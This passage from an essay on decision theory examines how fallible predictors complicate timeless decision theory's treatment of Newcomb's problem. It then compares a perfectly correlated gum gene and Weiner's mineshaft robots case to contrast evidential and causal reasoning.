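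### Fallible predictors in timeless decision theory

The same gap appears in Yudkowsky's makeshift treatment of a fallible predictor, in which the arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction is 90% reliable. That figure is right if the predictor copies Andy's reasoning and a random fault reverses the result one time in ten. But if the predictor makes an exact copy half of the time and otherwise predicts from where Andy grew up, with 80% accuracy, it is still right 90% of the time overall. If Andy's computation had a different output, only the predictions based on copies would change, so one-boxing gains $499,000 instead of $799,000.

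TDT's advice can even reverse with no change in the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time but makes a copy only once in every 2,000 predictions, and otherwise relies on what it knows about people's upbringing. One-boxing then gains an expected $500 through the copies and gives up $1,000, so TDT should recommend taking both boxes. To determine how reliable the arrow is, we need an account of how the predictor works, which its record alone can't provide.

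A fallible predictor's mistakes may not be random, either. Suppose a confirmed two-boxer has a whim to take one box on one day in a hundred. A good judge of character expects him to take both and is right 99% of the time, but if the two-boxer has the whim today, he will almost certainly find the box empty. Neal makes a similar point about people in general. Someone who faces a 90% predictor may suspect that she belongs to the unusual tenth of people whom it gets wrong, but few people could seriously believe that they are among those whom a 99.99% predictor gets wrong.

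### A gene without exceptions

In Louie's population, every carrier of the gum gene chews gum and nobody else does, so the gene matches people's choices as exactly as a perfect predictor's forecasts would. Two of the four death rates then apply to no one, just as two of the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem cannot occur when the predictor is perfect.

We can no longer find out what commitments achieve by binding carriers to abstain, since a carrier who abstained would be an exception. But nobody would gain from such a commitment. If commitments escape the gene's influence, a carrier who binds herself to abstain raises her risk from 89% to 99%. If they don't, no carrier ever makes such a commitment and keeps it. With a perfect predictor, however, people can commit themselves to either choice, and the contents of the box will match their choice.

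One reader of Yudkowsky's paper imagined a gene of this kind that everyone has heard about. In this scenario, decision theorists who publish arguments for chewing always turn out to be carriers, and people who test negative still refuse gum, giving absurd-sounding reasons. The reader thought trying to escape this gene would be as futile as trying to trick Newcomb's predictor, which made the two problems much closer. They are closer in that respect, but a two-boxer who tricked the predictor would leave with $1,001,000, while a carrier who escaped the gene would only lose the protection of gum.

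If the gene determines what these people do and they invent reasons afterwards, advice is useless to them. If the gene instead makes its carriers receptive to the argument for chewing gum, the argument can still help, because it persuades only carriers, whom gum protects most.

In a case that Yudkowsky takes from Weiner, everyone with the trait makes the same choice, but a few people without it make that choice too. Your friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some of the people around you are robots but can't tell that they are, and they have rockets in their heels that will lift them out of the shaft during a rescue. All robots decide to jump in, and nearly all humans decide not to. Suppose one person in ten is a robot and 1% of humans jump. Out of 1,000 people, 109 will jump, and 100 of those will have rockets. An evidential agent who decides to jump therefore gives herself a 92% chance of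 flying out, while a causal agent puts her chance at 10% whatever she decides. If all 1,000 had bound themselves in advance to jump, 900 would have gone down without rockets.
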